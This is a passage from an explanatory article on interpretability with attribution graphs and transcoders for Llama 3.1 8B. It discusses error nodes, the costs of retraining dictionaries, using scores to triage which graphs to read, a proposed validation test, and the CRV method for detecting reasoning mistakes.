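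A more specialised dictionary might help if the prompt differs from the text used in training. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* provides some indirect evidence. It trained transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10 billion tokens of text, then trained a copy further on a million chat conversations, which resemble the model's usual input. Graphs from the specialised copy were slightly better for detecting faulty reasoning on two tasks and slightly worse on a third. These results don't measure reconstruction error, so the specialised copy may still have reduced particular error nodes.

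An analyst can also keep the existing transcoder and train a second one to predict the first one's error from the MLP's input. The edges in an attribution graph are computed by adding and multiplying by fixed numbers, so the old error node's contribution splits exactly between the new features and a smaller error.

In the invented example from earlier, the error (0.3, −0.4) contributes −0.5 to a later feature with the encoder vector (1, 2). Suppose a new feature accounts for (0.3, −0.3) of this error:

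| | Vector | Contribution to the later feature |
|---|---|---|
| Old error | (0.3, −0.4) | −0.5 |
| New feature | (0.3, −0.3) | −0.3 |
| Remaining error | (0, −0.1) | −0.2 |

The existing features and the edges between them stay the same. The new feature has incoming edges, so the analyst can trace part of the path further back.

Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on the two parts of an existing SAE's error and recovered a little under half of the variance in those parts, which gives a rough idea of the possible gain. If a dictionary misses 20% of the variance and a second one recovers 45% of that, 11% is still missing. The gain could be quite different for transcoders, or for training on the whole error at once.

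A second dictionary may also learn to correct the first one's mistakes instead of finding missing features. In an earlier example with two overlapping features, the first dictionary activated a feature that wasn't present, which left an error of (−0.36, −0.48). A second dictionary could learn a feature that cancels this false activation:

−0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.36, −0.48)

The error node would disappear, but the graph would contain two features that don't correspond to anything in the model. LLM4Decompile similarly replaced Ghidra's placeholders with invented names and types. Before trusting a new feature, an analyst should check that it does more than cancel an old one.

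Replacing the whole dictionary is more disruptive. Birardi and Paulo note, citing earlier research, that a broad feature may split into several narrower ones when a dictionary grows. Labels and conclusions from old graphs may then no longer apply.

| Response | Cost | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a prototype | Reading a function, then a few keystrokes | Every call to that function |
| Correct a stack value at one call | Reading a function, then a few keystrokes | One place |
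| Ablate an error node | One extra run of the model | One prompt, and the graph stays as it was |
| Build a graph for a related prompt | Usually seconds or minutes of computing, plus reading time | The related prompt |
| Train a second dictionary | A training run | Every graph, with the old features unchanged |
| Replace the dictionary | A training run and new labels | Every graph, with possible changes to all features |

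Training the transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B required 32 Nvidia H200 processors, so training a transcoder to repair a single graph would rarely be worthwhile. A decompiler repair can also affect the whole program, but the analyst usually knows exactly what changed and can undo it.

### Using scores to decide what to read

Reading a graph takes much longer than computing it. Birardi and Paulo cite a report that an experienced person needs about two hours to read the graph for one prompt. Anthropic's researchers use the completeness and replacement scores to flag prompts that their method handles poorly. They say they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

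At two hours per graph, an analyst with that success rate would spend eight hours for each satisfying one. If the scores could reject half of the unsatisfying graphs without losing any good ones, the analyst would read 2.5 graphs on average for every four prompts, which would take five hours. That would be a useful saving, but we can't tell from the reported success rate how many of the unsatisfying graphs had low scores. Some may have had high scores, because frozen attention can make a graph useless without adding to its error nodes.

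Birardi and Paulo's results also suggest that a higher score doesn't necessarily make a graph a better guide to interventions. On the Dallas prompt, they compared their automatic grouping of features with one made by hand:

| | Automatic | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Features included | 458 | 21 |
| Completeness | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Replacement | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Successful swaps | 40 of 49 | 38 of 49 |

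Each swap gave the model a city in another state, weakened the features linked to that state, and strengthened those linked to Texas, Dallas and Austin. A swap succeeded if the model then answered "Austin". Swaps using randomly chosen features never succeeded. The automatic grouping had much higher scores but only two more successes.

This comparison doesn't test error nodes, though. Both groupings come from graphs of the same prompt made with the same transcoder, and their scores differ mainly because one includes far more features. The source features also came from the automatic method in both cases, since no hand-made groupings exist for the other 49 states.

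### A test that nobody seems to have run

No published study seems to have tested whether a high error share predicts that an intervention will contradict the graph. Without such a test, researchers can't know how much a low score should reduce their confidence.

Such a test could work as follows:

1. Build graphs for several hundred varied prompts and record how much of the path strength comes from error nodes.
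2. Use each graph to predict the effect of suppressing a feature on a later feature and on the output, including the size of the effect.
3. Suppress the feature in the original model without freezing attention.
4. Count a contradiction if the effect goes in the wrong direction or is less than half the predicted size.
5. Compare the contradiction rates for graphs with high and low error shares, matched for prompt length, the model's confidence and the strength of the intervention.

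The error share would be a useful warning if interventions contradicted 15% of the low-error graphs and 45% of the high-error ones, but nearly useless if the rates were 28% and 32%.

A second version would compare features within a single graph. If predictions fail more often for features that receive much of their input from error nodes, analysts could use those nodes to decide which parts of a graph to doubt. This design also avoids the problem that some prompts are harder than others.

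An analyst could conveniently start with the data Birardi and Paulo released from 44,596 interventions. But these cover only 82 entities, each with its own graph, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of interventions. A failed swap also has several possible causes. Success rates ranged from 78% for book authors to 19% for painters, and the researchers couldn't tell whether failures in the weaker areas came from their grouping method, the graphs or the transcoders. Some state capitals were hard to produce, probably because the model rarely outputs them anyway.

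### Detecting a mistake by the model

An error node marks a fault in the explanation, not a mistake by the model. For instance, the model appropriately refused the macro request, even though the graph of that refusal explained little.

Researchers from Meta and the University of Edinburgh use attribution graphs to look for a model's mistakes. They first released their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), in October 2025. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write out its reasoning while solving logic problems, arithmetic problems and school-level word problems from the GSM8K collection. They built a graph for each reasoning step and measured properties such as the number of features, the strength of their influence and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these measurements whether the step was correct.

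For the logic and arithmetic problems, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* kept a step only if a program and a larger language model gave it the same label, correct or incorrect. For GSM8K, it used the language model's labels alone. The scores below give the probability that a method rates a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.50.

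| Task | Steps | Incorrect | Best other method | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 126,624 | 0.2% | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 0.63 | 0.70 |

CRV was the best method on all three tasks, but because mistakes are rare, most of the steps it flags would be correct. To catch 95% of the arithmetic mistakes, it has to flag 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, about 120 would be incorrect. CRV would catch 114 of these and also flag about 3,660 correct ones, so about 3% of the flagged steps would contain a mistake.

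The signs of a mistake also differ between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.57 on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K scored 0.46 on the logic problems, slightly worse than guessing. Training one classifier on all three tasks largely solved this for arithmetic and GSM8K, but its score on logic was well below that of a classifier trained only on logic.

Some of CRV's success may come from text length. On the researchers' poster, the number of active features separates correct and incorrect GSM8K steps better than the other four measures shown. But the transcoders keep at most 128 features at each of 32 layers, or 4,096 per token, so this number probably depends mostly on how many tokens the model has processed. The plotted range of roughly 0.5 to 2 million features would correspond to about 120 to 490 tokens. The researchers also discard everything after the first incorrect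 step, so an incorrect step is always the last one kept from its solution. A classifier could therefore beat chance just by rating later steps as more likely to be incorrect. None of the methods compared with CRV uses length alone. CRV did keep its advantage on arithmetic problems with the same number of operations, but that comparison doesn't control for a step's position in the solution.

Two cases are more convincing evidence that graphs can help explain mistakes. In the first, the model was asked to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. CRV flagged this step, and the researchers traced it to a multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero, the model added the 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. In the second case, they corrected a mistake by strengthening a multiplication feature.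 Both repairs changed features, which have recognisable meanings, rather than error nodes.

According to the paper's appendix, CRV's classifier receives the number of error nodes left after pruning, their total influence and their average influence, although the main text lists only tokens, features and outputs as nodes. The paper doesn't test how much these three numbers contribute. Removing all the measures of node influence and activation lowered the arithmetic score from 0.92 to 0.88, but that group includes many measures of ordinary features. None of the five measures on the poster is specific to error nodes.

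An analyst could retrain the classifier without the three error-node measures, and then with only those measures, to see whether they help detect mistakes. If they do, that may be because unusual problems are harder for both the transcoder and the model. A large error would then help predict a mistake without showing that the missing computation caused it.
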